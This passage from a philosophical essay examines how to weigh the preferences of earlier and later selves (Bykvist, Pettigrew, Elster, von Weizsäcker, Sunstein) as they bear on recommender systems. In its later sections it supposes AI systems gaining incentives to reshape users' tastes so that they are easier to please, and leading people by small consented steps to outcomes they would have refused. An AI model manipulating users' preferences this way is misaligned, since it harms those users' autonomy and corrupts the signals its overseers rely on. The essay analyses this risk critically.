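Arvan reports the objection that a chooser can't know whether she will turn into someone who wishes she had never found out. The paper *Choosing to be changed* adds that curiosity can't be the only basis for the choice, because that would ignore moral reasons and the chooser's practical identity, roughly the roles and commitments by which she defines herself. Curiosity alone also gives her no reason to prefer having a child to using heroin, since either would introduce her to a new self. Paul says that a person with several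 transformative options must choose which kind of life to discover, but if she can't evaluate any of them from the inside, she needs another reason to prefer one.

### Commitment and aspiration

Chang doubts that Paul's cases threaten rational choice at all, partly because she thinks we can know beforehand what most experiences are like. She is more interested in choices that themselves change people, before any new experience does. For example, a Hollywood plastic surgeon might give up her wealth to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone. On Chang's view, the surgeon creates a new reason to do the work by committing herself to it, and this is part of what makes her a different person.

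Most theories of rational choice deny that choosing something can create a reason for it. If it could, a mafioso could give himself a reason to shoot his enemy's kneecaps just by deciding to. Chang replies that the power to create reasons has limits. In her wider work, she confines it to cases where the reasons a person already has don't settle what to do, and the mafioso already has plenty of reasons not to shoot. Commitment could more plausibly create a reason to have a child, since a woman may have good reasons on both sides and no way to rank them.

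If Chang is right, a mother's later approval may be more than a side effect of having had the child, because it can express a commitment she made beforehand. But a woman who commits to a childless life also creates reasons for living that way, so an adviser can't use the theory to decide which life to recommend. No one else can make the commitment for her either. A system that plays someone jazz until she likes it has caused an event that changes her, without any commitment on her part.

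Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), questions whether such changes usually depend on one decisive choice. A vampire is made with a bite, but most people grow into parenthood or a love of music over years, partly through their own efforts. Callard's aspirant is trying to acquire a value that she so far grasps only dimly. One example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music has something in it she can't yet hear. She doesn't love the music yet, so she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic. They stand in for the better reasons she will have if she succeeds, and she knows they are inadequate. An ambitious person, by contrast, pursues something whose value he thinks he already understands, such as wealth.

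When someone aspires to a value, her later self has a kind of authority that Paul's vampires lack. The student wants her taste corrected, and she treats the listener she hopes to become as a better judge than she is now. This is a fuller version of Beaulieu's reply to Rosati, that a later verdict matters to someone who already wishes she had broader tastes. It also explains why the student has reason to persist through weeks when she enjoys the music less than her old songs. But aspiring to a value doesn't make it worth having, since people also work hard to acquire the values of a cult.

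Neither the contented child-free woman in Paul's talk nor the original jazz listener aspires to anything of this sort, so Callard's account gives their later selves no special standing. A different listener might rate a jazz album 3 but keep playing it because she wants to learn to hear what her friends hear in it. A recommender would infer from her plays that she already likes jazz and from her rating that she should hear less of it. To help her, it would need to know what she was trying to become, and the simplest way to find out is to ask her.

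## Marrying or staying single: how to weigh earlier and later selves

Someone can know how a choice will change her and still not know what to choose. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, imagines a person deciding whether to marry who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she doesn't. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, explains that marriage would give her perfectionist ideas that her own marriage couldn't live up to, while staying single would leave her with laxer standards, by which marriage looks good. Unlike Paul's prospective mother, who lacks information about what motherhood is like, this woman knows how she will feel either way.

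### "You'll be glad you did"

The common advice to do whatever you will be glad you did doesn't help the woman deciding about marriage, since she will regret either choice. Pettigrew describes a similar case in a 2018 draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a great novel she has had in mind for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above anything the novel could meet, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had written it because she will know it would have met them.

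Under mutual endorsement, any choice satisfies the advice. In Bykvist's example, a philosopher choosing between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden will come to prefer whichever life he picks. He might decide to go by the preferences he will actually have, but those depend on his choice. To find out which life is right for him, he would first have to know which one he will lead, and once he believes he knows that, he has nothing left to deliberate about.

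Gladness about a choice is sometimes poor evidence for it, even when the gladness is certain. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove that risk. She would most likely love the child she conceived now so much that she wouldn't swap it for any other. She would be glad she hadn't waited, but she should still wait. Her gladness would come from an attachment that she would presumably also form to a child conceived later.

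### Rating each life from the inside

Bykvist proposes that each possible self should have a say, but only about the life she leads. He illustrates cases like the marriage problem with numbers. A positive number means that she favours a life, a negative one that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral. If we take his first option to be single life, the numbers are these:

| Path taken | Her rating of single life | Her rating of married life |
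|---|---|---|
| Stays single | −2 | 0 |
| Marries | 8 | 6 |

On Bykvist's view, we should compare the −2 she would give single life while living it with the 6 she would give married life while living it. Marriage is therefore better for her, even though as a wife she will think single life would have been an 8. He holds that her attitude to a life she isn't leading is irrelevant to how good that life is for her. He argues that the 6 already accounts for any regret she feels in the marriage, because it is her attitude to her whole married life.

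The proposal can go against a preference she has on both paths. If we swap the two numbers in the top row, she prefers single life whether or not she marries, but Bykvist still ranks marriage higher, by 6 to 0. He supports this with a starker case, in which someone would detest both lives (−20) if she led the first and love both (20) if she led the second. She has no preference between them on either path, but it would be absurd to call them equally good for her. This is convincing as a claim about how good the lives are, but much weaker as a reason for anyone else to push her into a marriage she would rather avoid both before and after the wedding.

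The obvious alternative, following any preference she would have on both of the two paths being compared, can produce a cycle. A listener might prefer pop to jazz whether she ended up with pop or jazz, jazz to folk whether she ended up with jazz or folk, and folk to pop whether she ended up with folk or pop. Bykvist shows that this can happen even if each of her possible selves has a consistent ranking.

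For the original jazz listener, Bykvist compares a 6 for pop with an 8 for jazz, which favours the month of jazz. In the mutual regret version, he compares 3 with 4, which again favours the month, although she would complain afterwards. But Bykvist assumes for simplicity that a person has the same attitudes throughout any one life. This leaves out the listener as she is before the month, who rates a year of jazz at 3, and he says his theory doesn't settle conflicts between attitudes held at different times.

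### What an abandoned preference can still claim

Once the listener loves jazz, her preference for pop is in the past. Derek Parfit asked in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) whether past preferences still give people reasons to act. In one of his examples, a man who has always wanted to be a poet changes his mind. It would be odd for him to write poems now for the sake of his younger self. Parfit used the example against the view that a rational person gives equal weight to all her past, present and future desires, because on that view the man would seem to still have a reason to write poems.

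Many desires are conditional on their own persistence, an idea Bykvist credits to Parfit. A bachelor may want to be married only if he would still want it once he was. If he would stop wanting it, marrying would not satisfy the desire he has now. Ideals do not have this condition. Someone who wants to be honest wants this even for a future in which he has become dishonest and no longer cares.

The listener wants to hear pop because she enjoys it, so her preference is probably conditional on that enjoyment. Bob wanted an AI system never to show him conspiracy theories, and he probably didn't mean "unless I come to believe them". Diana wanted her AI trainer to leave her alone because she was tired, and she might not have wanted that wish to apply once the tiredness passed. A designer could try to tell conditional preferences from unconditional ones by asking each person beforehand whether they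 would still want the same thing if they came to feel differently.

But honouring every unconditional wish would give earlier selves a great deal of power over later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit an aristocrat's fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". A value learner that obeyed such instructions could bind a sixty-year-old woman to beliefs she held at twenty and has since given up.

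Susanne Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* describes a more limited principle of his, that we should give weight to our past selves' values when we are now justly benefiting from their sacrifices. His character Blandine wanted for years to play in a band but has lost all interest and hopes to study physics. If she had gone without holidays to save for a career in music, and those savings would now pay for her physics degree, she might owe her younger self something. The jazz listener's earlier self made no comparable sacrifice.

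### A weighted sum of selves

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, had already observed that a person's idea of the good at one time may radically conflict with her idea of it at another. Pettigrew came to the problem while struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He knew that parenthood might change what he valued, and concluded, as Pettigrew wrote in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. The score of an act a is then:

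Score(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Uᵢ(o)

Uᵢ(o) is how highly self i values outcome o, and wᵢ is that self's weight. The weights sum to one and can cover past, present and future selves. The probabilities P(o | a) are the person's current ones. Burri explains that in Pettigrew's view, defensible current beliefs already take account of what the person's other selves think.

Suppose the earlier listener has weight w and the later one 1 − w. If the system leaves her alone, her tastes don't change, so the pop path scores 6 whatever the weights. The jazz path scores:

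3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

This is more than 6 only if w is below 0.4. Setting w to 0 gives Bykvist's comparison of 8 with 6. Setting it to 1 means choosing by current preferences alone, which Villiger describes as standard decision theory, and pop then scores higher, 6 to 3.

This calculation counts only the selves who would exist on each path. If she stays with pop, the jazz lover never exists, so her opinion of pop doesn't count. If merely possible selves count too, the jazz lover's rating of 4 also lowers the score of the pop path, as in the opening example. There, exposure won once the later self's weight passed 3/7, which means w below 4/7, or about 0.57. When w is between 0.4 and 0.57, the decision depends on whether merely possible selves count.

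Bykvist gives a good reason to leave out a self the person never becomes. Suppose a woman would rate single life 0 and marriage 20 whichever she chose, so marriage is clearly better for her. If she could also enter a convent, after which she would rate single life 50 and marriage 5, summing the ratings of all three possible selves gives single life 50 and marriage 45. The convent option reverses the order of the other two even though she doesn't take it. A recommender that used this method with a thousand genres might have to include the preferences of a thousand possible listeners who will never exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Briggs also gives priority to a person's actual preferences over counterfactual ones, without favouring her present preferences over her future ones.

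### Putting the ratings on one scale

Leaving out possible selves makes the calculation more sensitive to how each self uses the scale. Suppose the month of jazz made the listener a more generous scorer, so that each of her later ratings is two points too high. Her corrected ratings are 2 for pop and 6 for jazz. When both selves vote on both paths, the correction lowers both paths' scores equally and the threshold stays at 4/7. When only existing selves vote, the jazz path's score drops to 3w + 6(1 − w), which is below pop's score of 6 for any w above zero, so pop wins.

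The version that counts possible selves therefore only requires us to compare gaps, for example to judge whether the later listener's 4-point preference for jazz is stronger than the earlier one's 3-point preference for pop. The other version also requires us to compare levels, which we can't do from her choices between pop and jazz.

Bykvist replies that we compare attitudes between people all the time. We understand someone who says that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, even if we disagree about what makes it true. He also points out that some comparisons don't need a fine scale, because a life that someone would favour is better for her than one she would disfavour, however strong the feelings. This settles his marriage case, where the numbers are −2 and 6, but not the listener's, because she would favour either year.

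Pettigrew considers several ways to build a common scale. The Zero-One Rule rescales each self's ratings so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1. With only pop and jazz on the list, the pop path scores 1 and the jazz path scores 1 − w, where w is the earlier self's weight, so the pop path scores higher unless w is 0. The rule discards the difference between a mild preference and a strong one, and its results depend on which other options are on the list.

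He proposes matching intervals. Roughly, one looks for two outcomes whose difference matters equally to both selves, and uses that difference as the unit. For the listener, it might be the difference between a quiet flat and a noisy one, since a month of jazz probably doesn't change how much that matters. To compare levels as well, a designer would need an outcome that both selves would rate the same, perhaps a year without music. Paul doubts that people can make such comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare, which suggests that the comparisons are difficult. Paul's doubt is most serious for someone becoming a vampire, since the bite may leave nothing unchanged to measure against, whereas a new taste in music leaves most of a person's life as it was.

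### Choosing the weights

Even with a perfect scale, someone has to choose w. Giving each self equal weight sounds fair, and at w = 0.5 the jazz path scores 5.5 and loses to pop. One could instead give each year equal weight. If the listener has ten years of pop behind her and one year of jazz ahead, the earlier self then gets a weight of about 0.91, and pop wins easily. If only the time after the month counts, the later self gets all the weight, and jazz wins.

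Burri points out that Pettigrew's theory of rationality requires only that the weights sum to one. In the second part of his book, Pettigrew discusses which weights are reasonable and argues for giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present self, for example because they share more of her memories and values. This protects people from alienation and keeps them from dropping their values as soon as another set would be easier to satisfy.

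Burri tests this idea on one of Pettigrew's examples. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, and giving more weight to selves closer to his present one supports that. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give more weight to the later Fernanda because her values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but only because it allows almost any weights. Burri concludes that the theory offers limited practical guidance, and doubts that decision theory can do much better.

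Weighting by closeness also favours whoever is choosing, so it gives extra weight to the pop listener before the month and to the jazz lover afterwards. A designer who used the rule would still have to decide when to apply it, which amounts to deciding between the two selves again.

Paul's more basic complaint is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like third parties, when she should see them as herself. This has some force when a woman is deciding about her own life. A recommender is a third party to all of the listener's selves, so it can hardly avoid treating them that way, but it also has less right to pick the weights. A woman who favours her present values is deciding what sort of person to be, and a company that sets her w to 0.3 makes that decision for her. In *Nudging for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew draws on his account to look for a better test of nudges than whether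 people approve afterwards. For a recommender, the most defensible version would let the listener set w herself before the month begins.

### Selves that are easy to please

The weighted sum has another weakness when the system that calculates it can also change the people whose ratings it counts. Suppose a recommender could change a listener so that she rates an endless synthesiser loop at 10, although she rates it 1 today. The loop then scores w + 10(1 − w), or 10 − 9w, and beats pop whenever w is below about 0.44. If the scale has no upper limit, the system can make the loop win at any w below 1 by getting her later self to rate it highly enough. At w = 0.9, a later rating of 52 would suffice.

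Capping the scale at 10 prevents this, but the system could instead produce many contented selves in succession. If every self has an equal vote, nine later selves reduce the earlier listener's weight to 0.1. Designers could respond by fixing the earlier self's total weight in advance.

The system could do this without any ill will towards her, because it can get a high score more easily when the person is easy to satisfy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites Pettigrew's proposal in its case against freezing people's preferences. It also warns that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make users' preferences more predictable. Since predictable users are generally easier to please, a system that maximised the weighted sum could have this incentive.

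Philosophers have considered the same problem in cases that don't involve computers. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a case from Richard Arneson, in which someone with a spouse, close friends and a love of philosophy and mountain biking is offered a pill that would instantly replace all these desires with others. If the new desires were simple enough, she would end up more satisfied, but most people would refuse the pill. Bykvist could object that desires produced by a pill don't count, since he assumes that all the desires in his model are rational, autonomous and authentic. That requirement would also exclude preferences produced by the loop, but applying it requires knowing where a preference came from, which the ratings don't show.

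Another response is to penalise the system for making people easier to please. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, a draft that applies Pettigrew's framework to an AI system's own goals, suggests penalising either what it calls utility sweetening or effort. For the listener, the sweetening penalty could be a share w of the 5 points by which her rating of jazz rises. Subtracting it from her later rating gives 8 − 5w, which is the weighted sum again, so choosing the size of the penalty is the same as choosing the earlier self's weight. If the loop is available, no weight leads the system to choose jazz, because jazz beats pop only when w is below 0.4 and beats the loop only when w is above 0.5.

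## Country life and city life: preferences that follow what is available

People often come to like what they have without anyone setting out to change them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses someone who prefers the country while living there, then moves to the city and comes to prefer the city. She has tried both, so Mill would accept her as a judge. Elster asks what she would prefer if she moved back. If she came to prefer the country again, she was only adapting to wherever she lived. If she still preferred the city, she had probably learned something about city life, because people don't unlearn that just by leaving.

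Elster named his book after the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He uses "adaptive preferences" to mean wants that unconsciously shrink to fit what a person can get. The term excludes wants that people deliberately train themselves to have. He was criticizing the utilitarian practice of judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, fencing off the vines does the fox no harm, since he no longer wants the grapes. Similarly, a music service that dropped jazz might receive few complaints after a year or two, and its designers could wrongly conclude that nobody had wanted jazz.

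### Moving back as a test

Elster's contrast might separate learning from taste change, which a log of plays can't do. A designer could give the listener her month of jazz, then a few months of pop, and then ask her to rate both again. If she has gone back to 6 for pop and 3 for jazz, the month only got her used to jazz. If she still gives pop 4 and jazz 8, the month had a more lasting effect. The trial by Porcaro and colleagues came close to this design. Participants' openness rose slightly, but the rise did not clearly last. That looks like adaptation, though a rise so small could also have been chance.

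But a preference can survive the move back without having come from learning. A heroin user may crave the drug for years after his supply ends, and Bob may go on believing conspiracy theories long after the system stops showing them to him. A preference that did come from learning can also fade. If the violinist gave up music for ten years, she might lose the skill of following the viola's theme and return to the songs she grew up with. Losing that skill would not be evidence that she had been wrong about the quartets. Parents and vampires can't move back, so we can't observe whether their preferences would survive.

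Even when the test works as Elster intended, only one of its results helps anyone choose between the two preferences. If the person still prefers the city after returning to the country, her later self knew more and deserves some deference. If her preference reverses, then living in the city produced her preference for the city, but by the same reasoning living in the country produced her preference for the country. That result gives the designer no reason to favor either self. It shows only that she tends to like the place where she lives, which is mutual endorsement again.

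Elster also proposes a condition about freedom. If someone is free to do a thing and free not to do it, necessity can't be what makes her want it. This works for the fox, because a fox who turns down grapes within his reach probably doesn't want them. It is less useful for the listener, because her taste for jazz could still come from a month in which the system played little else, even though both kinds of music are a click away and she is free in Elster's sense.

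### When adapting is good for the person who has adapted

Rosa Terlazzo argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017) that a person can benefit from satisfying a preference that is adaptive in Elster's sense. "Prudentially" here means from the standpoint of the person's own interests. She combines Elster's topic with Paul's transformative experiences, and claims that the same adaptive preference can be good for the later self and still objectionable from the standpoint of the earlier one.

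A nineteen-year-old woman in a village wants to study medicine in the city. Her family can't pay, so she takes over the farm, and ten years later she loves it and has no wish to be a doctor. If someone now offered her a place at medical school, accepting it might well make her life worse, because her friends, her skills and most of what she cares about are on the farm. But she still had reason to complain at nineteen. She was going to change a great deal whatever happened, and becoming a doctor would have been a better change for her than becoming resigned to the farm.

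Terlazzo holds that both claims are true on the main theories of well-being, which say that a good life consists in getting what one wants, in having things that are good for anyone, such as knowledge and friendship, or in some mixture of the two. This is easy to see if well-being consists in getting what one wants. It takes more argument if well-being consists in having objective goods, but it is still plausible that a contented 29-year-old farmer will find more friendship and achievement where she is than at a university she no longer wants to attend.

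Whether to change someone and whether to change her back are therefore separate questions. If a recommender was wrong to turn the listener into a jazz lover, it doesn't follow that the company should now withhold jazz from her until she likes pop again. A company could abuse this by changing people first and then pointing out how much they would hate to be changed back. The earlier self's objection is useful in practice only if someone asks for it before the exposure.

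### Von Weizsäcker's definition

Economists have faced a more general form of the problem, because they judge an economy by how well it satisfies preferences that the economy itself helps to form. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks the rod is still usable if its length changes in a known and regular way. He first tried to show this in 1971 for a world with two goods. Many theorists believed that the result would not extend to more than two goods, and nobody followed it up until he returned to it in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005).

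His model assumes that if someone lives with the same bundle of goods for long enough, her tastes settle. Write U(a; b) for how highly a person used to b rates a. Her tastes are adaptive if, for any two bundles x and y:

U(y; x) > U(x; x) implies U(y; y) > U(x; y)

In his example, if someone living in Berlin would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris once she has moved there. This sense of "adaptive" is broader than Elster's. It covers people who get used to wealth as well as those who get used to going without, and also people whose tastes never change.

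The definition permits mutual endorsement, since a contented Berliner may become a contented Parisian, but it excludes mutual regret. Von Weizsäcker calls tastes that produce mutual regret anti-adaptive, and observes that a person with them can cycle through the same situations while believing that things are getting better. The woman in Bykvist's example would see marriage as better than single life, then divorce as better than marriage, and then be ready to marry again.

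Von Weizsäcker believes that human tastes are generally adaptive. Studies of consumer demand support him to some extent, because they find that people who have bought more of a good in the past tend to want more of it now. In *Adaptive preferences, normative individualism, and individual liberty*, a comment on the theory, Vanberg (2014) agrees that much everyday behaviour comes from wanting more of what one is used to. Boredom is an exception over short periods, such as when someone tires of an album after playing it for a month.

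### From the village to the city in two steps

An improving sequence is a series of bundles, each of which the person prefers to the one before it, judging by her tastes when she makes the move. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, presents two theorems that together imply that tastes are adaptive if and only if no improving sequence returns to its starting point. Both theorems require further assumptions about preferences.

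Three places to live show how this works. State 0 is a village, state 1 a town and state 2 a city. A woman rates a year in each, and her ratings depend on where she is used to living:

| Her tastes formed in | Village (0) | Town (1) | City (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village (0) | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Town (1) | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| City (2) | 1 | 5 | 8 |

As a villager, she rates the town 6 and the village 5, so she moves to the town. Once she is used to the town, she rates the city 7 and the town 6, so she moves again. In the city, she prefers it to everywhere else and stays. She approved of each move when she made it, but as a villager she would have refused to move directly to the city, because she rated it 4 and the village 5.

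She can't go round in a circle, and von Weizsäcker gives a short proof for cases like hers. It requires that nobody rates a place higher than the people who are used to it. The columns of the table meet this condition: the village gets its highest rating from the villager, the city gets its highest from the city-dweller, and the town's highest rating is a 6 that the villager and the town-dweller share. Now follow her rating of wherever she is:

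5 < 6 ≤ 6 < 7 ≤ 8

Her rating of the place where she lives rises whenever she moves, because she only moves to places she prefers. It can't fall while she settles in, because settling in never makes her like a place less. So once she has moved, her rating can't return to the 5 she started with.

The proof also suggests a way to compare the village with the city, even though the villager and the city-dweller each prefer where they live. An improving sequence leads from the village to the city, but none leads back. Von Weizsäcker thinks we may therefore count the city as superior, in a certain sense. Under his assumptions there is a fixed function V, which he calls a quasi-utility function, with V(y) > V(x) exactly when an improving sequence leads from x to y. Here V ranks the city first and the village last. Bykvist would reach the same ranking by comparing the levels of 5, 6 and 8 that the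 person gives each place while living there. But his method needs those levels to be comparable, while von Weizsäcker's needs only the direction of each preference.

### What the villager agreed to

This ranking overrides the villager, who thinks the city is the worst of the three. To justify it, von Weizsäcker adds what he calls the Improvement Axiom: people prefer an improving sequence to staying where they are, even though they know it will change their tastes. He considers this a weak assumption and says it is the only place where he compares one set of tastes with another.

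The assumption is reasonable for income, the case he mostly has in mind, because someone who grows richer while prices stay the same can still buy everything she bought before. But the villager can't keep the village when she moves to the city. If she judges the whole route by her present ratings and adds up the years, a year in the town followed by a year in the city is worth 6 + 4 = 10 to her, the same as two years in the village. A second year in the city makes the comparison 14 against 15, and every further year there makes the move look worse.

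If she could foresee all this, she would have a reason to refuse even the first move. She likes the town best, but she would know that living there would make her want the city. Unless she could bind herself to stay in the town, her real choice would be between the village at 5 and a future spent mostly in the city at 4. When she agreed to move to the town, she knew what it was like but didn't know that living there would lead her to the city.

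A value learner that asks for consent one step at a time would get her sincere consent twice and move her to the city. It would only have to keep suggesting small changes and act on the ones she accepted, without lying to her or even aiming for the city. A recommender could lead the pop listener to jazz in the same way, by suggesting pop songs with longer and longer saxophone solos. Since a person may accept two small steps but refuse a single step to the same place, the designer's choice of step size can determine whether the system gets her consent.

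The obvious remedy is to tell her, before the first step, where people like her have usually ended up and how they felt about it. If the system can predict the second move and doesn't tell her, her agreement to the first counts for much less. But giving the villager a permanent veto would go too far. Her rating of 4 for the city may rest on ignorance, and a rule that nobody may end up anywhere her earliest self disliked would also stop Callard's music student if she had started out hating symphonies. The two yeses show that nobody moved her against her will at the time, but they don't amount to the villager's consent to live in the city.

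### When the steps do run in a circle

Adaptive tastes can still form circles, as von Weizsäcker shows with an example of three baskets of goods. The example has the same pattern as Bykvist's cycle, in which a listener prefers pop to jazz, jazz to folk and folk to pop, regardless of which of the two she is used to. Her tastes are adaptive because she still prefers each new genre to the one she left. Yet a recommender could take her from jazz to pop to folk and back to jazz, and she would approve of every move. The short proof fails for her because no numbers can meet its condition at every step of the circle.

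Von Weizsäcker excludes such cases with assumptions that suit groceries better than ways of life. Goods must come in amounts that can vary smoothly, and more of everything must always be better. An indifference curve joins the bundles that a person likes equally, and if two sets of tastes produce different curves through the same bundle, those curves must not meet anywhere else. With more than two goods, he also assumes that whenever an improving sequence passes through an intermediate bundle, there is a more direct improving sequence. In his 2005 paper he concedes that he can't simply carry the theorem over to goods that come only in whole numbers. A choice between a village, a town and a city is of this kind. The woman avoids a circle because of her particular ratings, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that someone else would.

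The ranking V requires that people facing the same options end up in the same place, wherever they started. Without the town, the villager stays in the village and the city-dweller stays in the city. No improving sequence then connects the two places, so V does not rank them. Von Weizsäcker recognises this sort of case and says that people in it are likely to settle somewhere better than its neighbours but not the best overall. But it is strange that building a town halfway should determine whether the city is better for the villager than the village, when the town changes nothing about life in either. One can accept V as a description of where a series of approved steps can lead without treating it as a measure of how well someone's life is going.

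He also welcomes what he calls preference entrepreneurs, who launch products that most people would have voted against but later approve of. An entrepreneur who moved villagers straight to the city would win this approval, since city-dwellers rate the city at 8 and the village at 1. But city-dwellers moved to the village would also approve once they were used to it, rating the village at 5 and the city at 4, so later approval is a poor defence of either move.

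### Stigler and Becker on skill

Another school of economists would deny that the woman's tastes changed at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone. According to von Weizsäcker, they objected that the usual method of explaining differences in behavior by differences in taste is a tautology. They thought economists should look instead for differences in what people can afford, know or do.

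Music was one of their main examples. In their theory, people don't want hours of music as such. They want music appreciation, M, which they produce from listening time t and accumulated skill S:

M = f(t, S), with utility U(M, Z)

Z stands for everything else they enjoy, and U never changes. Listening today adds to S, so an hour of music produces more appreciation tomorrow, and people listen more as a result. On this view, the listener's jazz score rose from 3 to 8 because she got better at listening to jazz.

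The woman's ratings of the city can be read in the same way. City life takes skills such as finding her way around and making friends among strangers, and the 4, 7 and 8 would measure how much she could enjoy a year there with the skills of a villager, a town-dweller and a city-dweller. Her 4 would then be accurate for her first year but too low for her tenth. If she had expected to acquire the skills, and the early years weren't too unpleasant, she would have wanted to go from the start. On this reading, her earlier and later selves don't conflict, because as a villager she had only undervalued the time spent learning to live there.

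This causes trouble for Elster's test. If she moved back to the village and slowly came to prefer it again, Elster would say that she had been adapting all along. Stigler and Becker could say that her city skills had faded and her country skills had returned. Telling her beforehand which skills she will gain, and what they will let her enjoy, can partly separate the two accounts. If she now wants to go, she was undervaluing an investment. If she believes what she is told and still doesn't want to become someone who enjoys the city, her objection isn't about skill. Similarly, the earlier Bob would not be much reassured to learn that he would become very skilled at enjoying conspiracy theories. Stigler and Becker could always explain her refusal by adding another hidden skill, but a theory that can explain any refusal this way doesn't help a designer tell Bob from Diana.

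Von Weizsäcker replies that preferences serve a different purpose in judging an economy than in explaining behaviour. He compares them to votes, which still count even if a political scientist knows exactly what caused them. He argues that in a free society some decisions are legitimate because they are the person's own, whatever caused them. This is a good reason to respect the villager's refusal, even if it comes only from habit, and an equally good reason to respect the city-dweller's refusal to go back.

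### When the starting point creates the preference

So far the woman has had definite tastes before anyone offers her anything. In *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* (1993), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people sometimes have no such tastes. He starts from the Coase theorem. According to the theorem, if bargaining costs nothing, the level of pollution will be the same whether the law gives residents a right to clean air or a factory a right to pollute, because the two sides will trade until the right belongs to whoever values it more.

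The theorem assumes that how much each side values the right doesn't depend on who had it first. Sunstein thinks this is often false because people tend to value something more once they own it, a pattern psychologists call the endowment effect. Suppose the factory gains 70 from polluting. Residents who hold the right to clean air want at least 100 to give it up, but residents who don't hold it would pay only 40 to get it. If the law gives residents the right, the factory won't pay enough to buy it, and the air stays clean. If the law gives the factory the right, the residents won't pay enough to buy it, and the air gets dirty. Each result is efficient given the preferences people have under that law.

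A government can't avoid this problem by leaving the right unassigned and asking people what they want, because somebody always holds the right, short of anarchy. Nobody can therefore observe the preferences people would have without any law. Sunstein adds that people's wishes about the environment may adapt to the environment they have, much as Elster describes. People who have never swum in a clean river, for example, may not ask for one.

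The first playlist a recommender gives a new user is also a starting allocation. If Sunstein is right, that playlist may partly produce the pre-exposure preference that an anchored system tries to protect. The same doubt applies to using natural drift as a baseline, because drift always has a starting point. But Sunstein claims only that preferences sometimes depend on the allocation, and a company can find out how often. It could assign first playlists at random and check whether users given different playlists rank the genres differently a month later. If the rankings don't depend on the playlist, users have a stable earlier preference to respect. If they do, the company helped create the preference and can't cite it as an independent reason for what it plays next.

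### Changing a whole city at once

In 2007 Ljubljana announced plans that included closing its centre to cars. People protested, but once the zone existed, most approved of it. The case appears in *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026), an article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* about how to judge policies that may change what people want. Perhaps the protesters had feared that shops would close and then saw them stay open. In that case they learned something, and we should go by their later view. Or perhaps people favour whatever arrangement is in force, and would have switched back if the cars had returned.

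For small interventions, the article finds two promising ways of choosing between conflicting preferences. One is to choose the preference that fits better with the person's other attitudes. Simon always takes cake at the cafeteria, but while training for a marathon he regrets it and says he prefers fruit. His regret and his ambition both count in favour of fruit. The other is to look for preferences based on people's more lasting values. Someone who values walking more but never takes the stairs might be glad if her employer painted them to look like piano keys.

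Both methods need something else the person cares about to stay fixed while the preference changes. Moving the cake doesn't affect Simon's wish to run a marathon. Closing a city centre to cars might change how much people like being outdoors, how much they mind a slower journey, and even what they value in a city. If these attitudes all change together, the old and new preferences each fit the attitudes people held at the time. The same goes for moving from a village to a city, and for becoming a vampire in Paul's example. The methods probably work for a month of jazz, because it doesn't change most of what the listener cares about.

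For large interventions, the article proposes treating a person's preference as a range instead of looking for the true one. Some philosophers already argue that ordinary preferences are like this. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, points out that economists model people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy. The article's example is an energy-saving appliance with an even chance of gaining its owner €1,500 or losing her €1,000. If she counts losses double, it is worth 750 − 1,000 = −€250 to her. If she counts losses and gains equally, it is worth 750 − 500 = €250. A law requiring such appliances might move her from one attitude to the other, so the article puts the value somewhere between −€250 and €250.

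We still don't even know from this whether the law is good for her. To get further, the article follows Hausman and McPherson (2009), who deny in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. Preferences are still good evidence of welfare, and one can combine them with other evidence, such as a randomised trial of the appliance. But the other evidence should decide matters only within the range. If people would reject a policy under every set of tastes they might have, the government shouldn't impose it on them for their own good, however strong the other evidence is.

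The method gives a more cautious answer than von Weizsäcker's when applied to the village, town and city. The woman prefers the town to the village under all three sets of tastes, so her preferences alone are enough to recommend that move. They don't settle the move from the town to the city, because she rejects it by her village tastes and favours it by the other two. Settling it would take evidence of how her life was going, such as her health or friendships. A value learner that worked this way would help her move to the town, but wouldn't help her move on to the city without such evidence.

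The range is only as trustworthy as the tastes that go into it. The article excludes judgements based on false beliefs, such as the price Simon would ask for a football ticket if he wrongly thought it came with a seat. But a recommender could train someone to love an endless synthesiser loop without giving her any false beliefs about it, and the range would then widen to include that love. So the range protects people from having something imposed on them that they could never want, but protects them much less from a system that can make them want what it offers.

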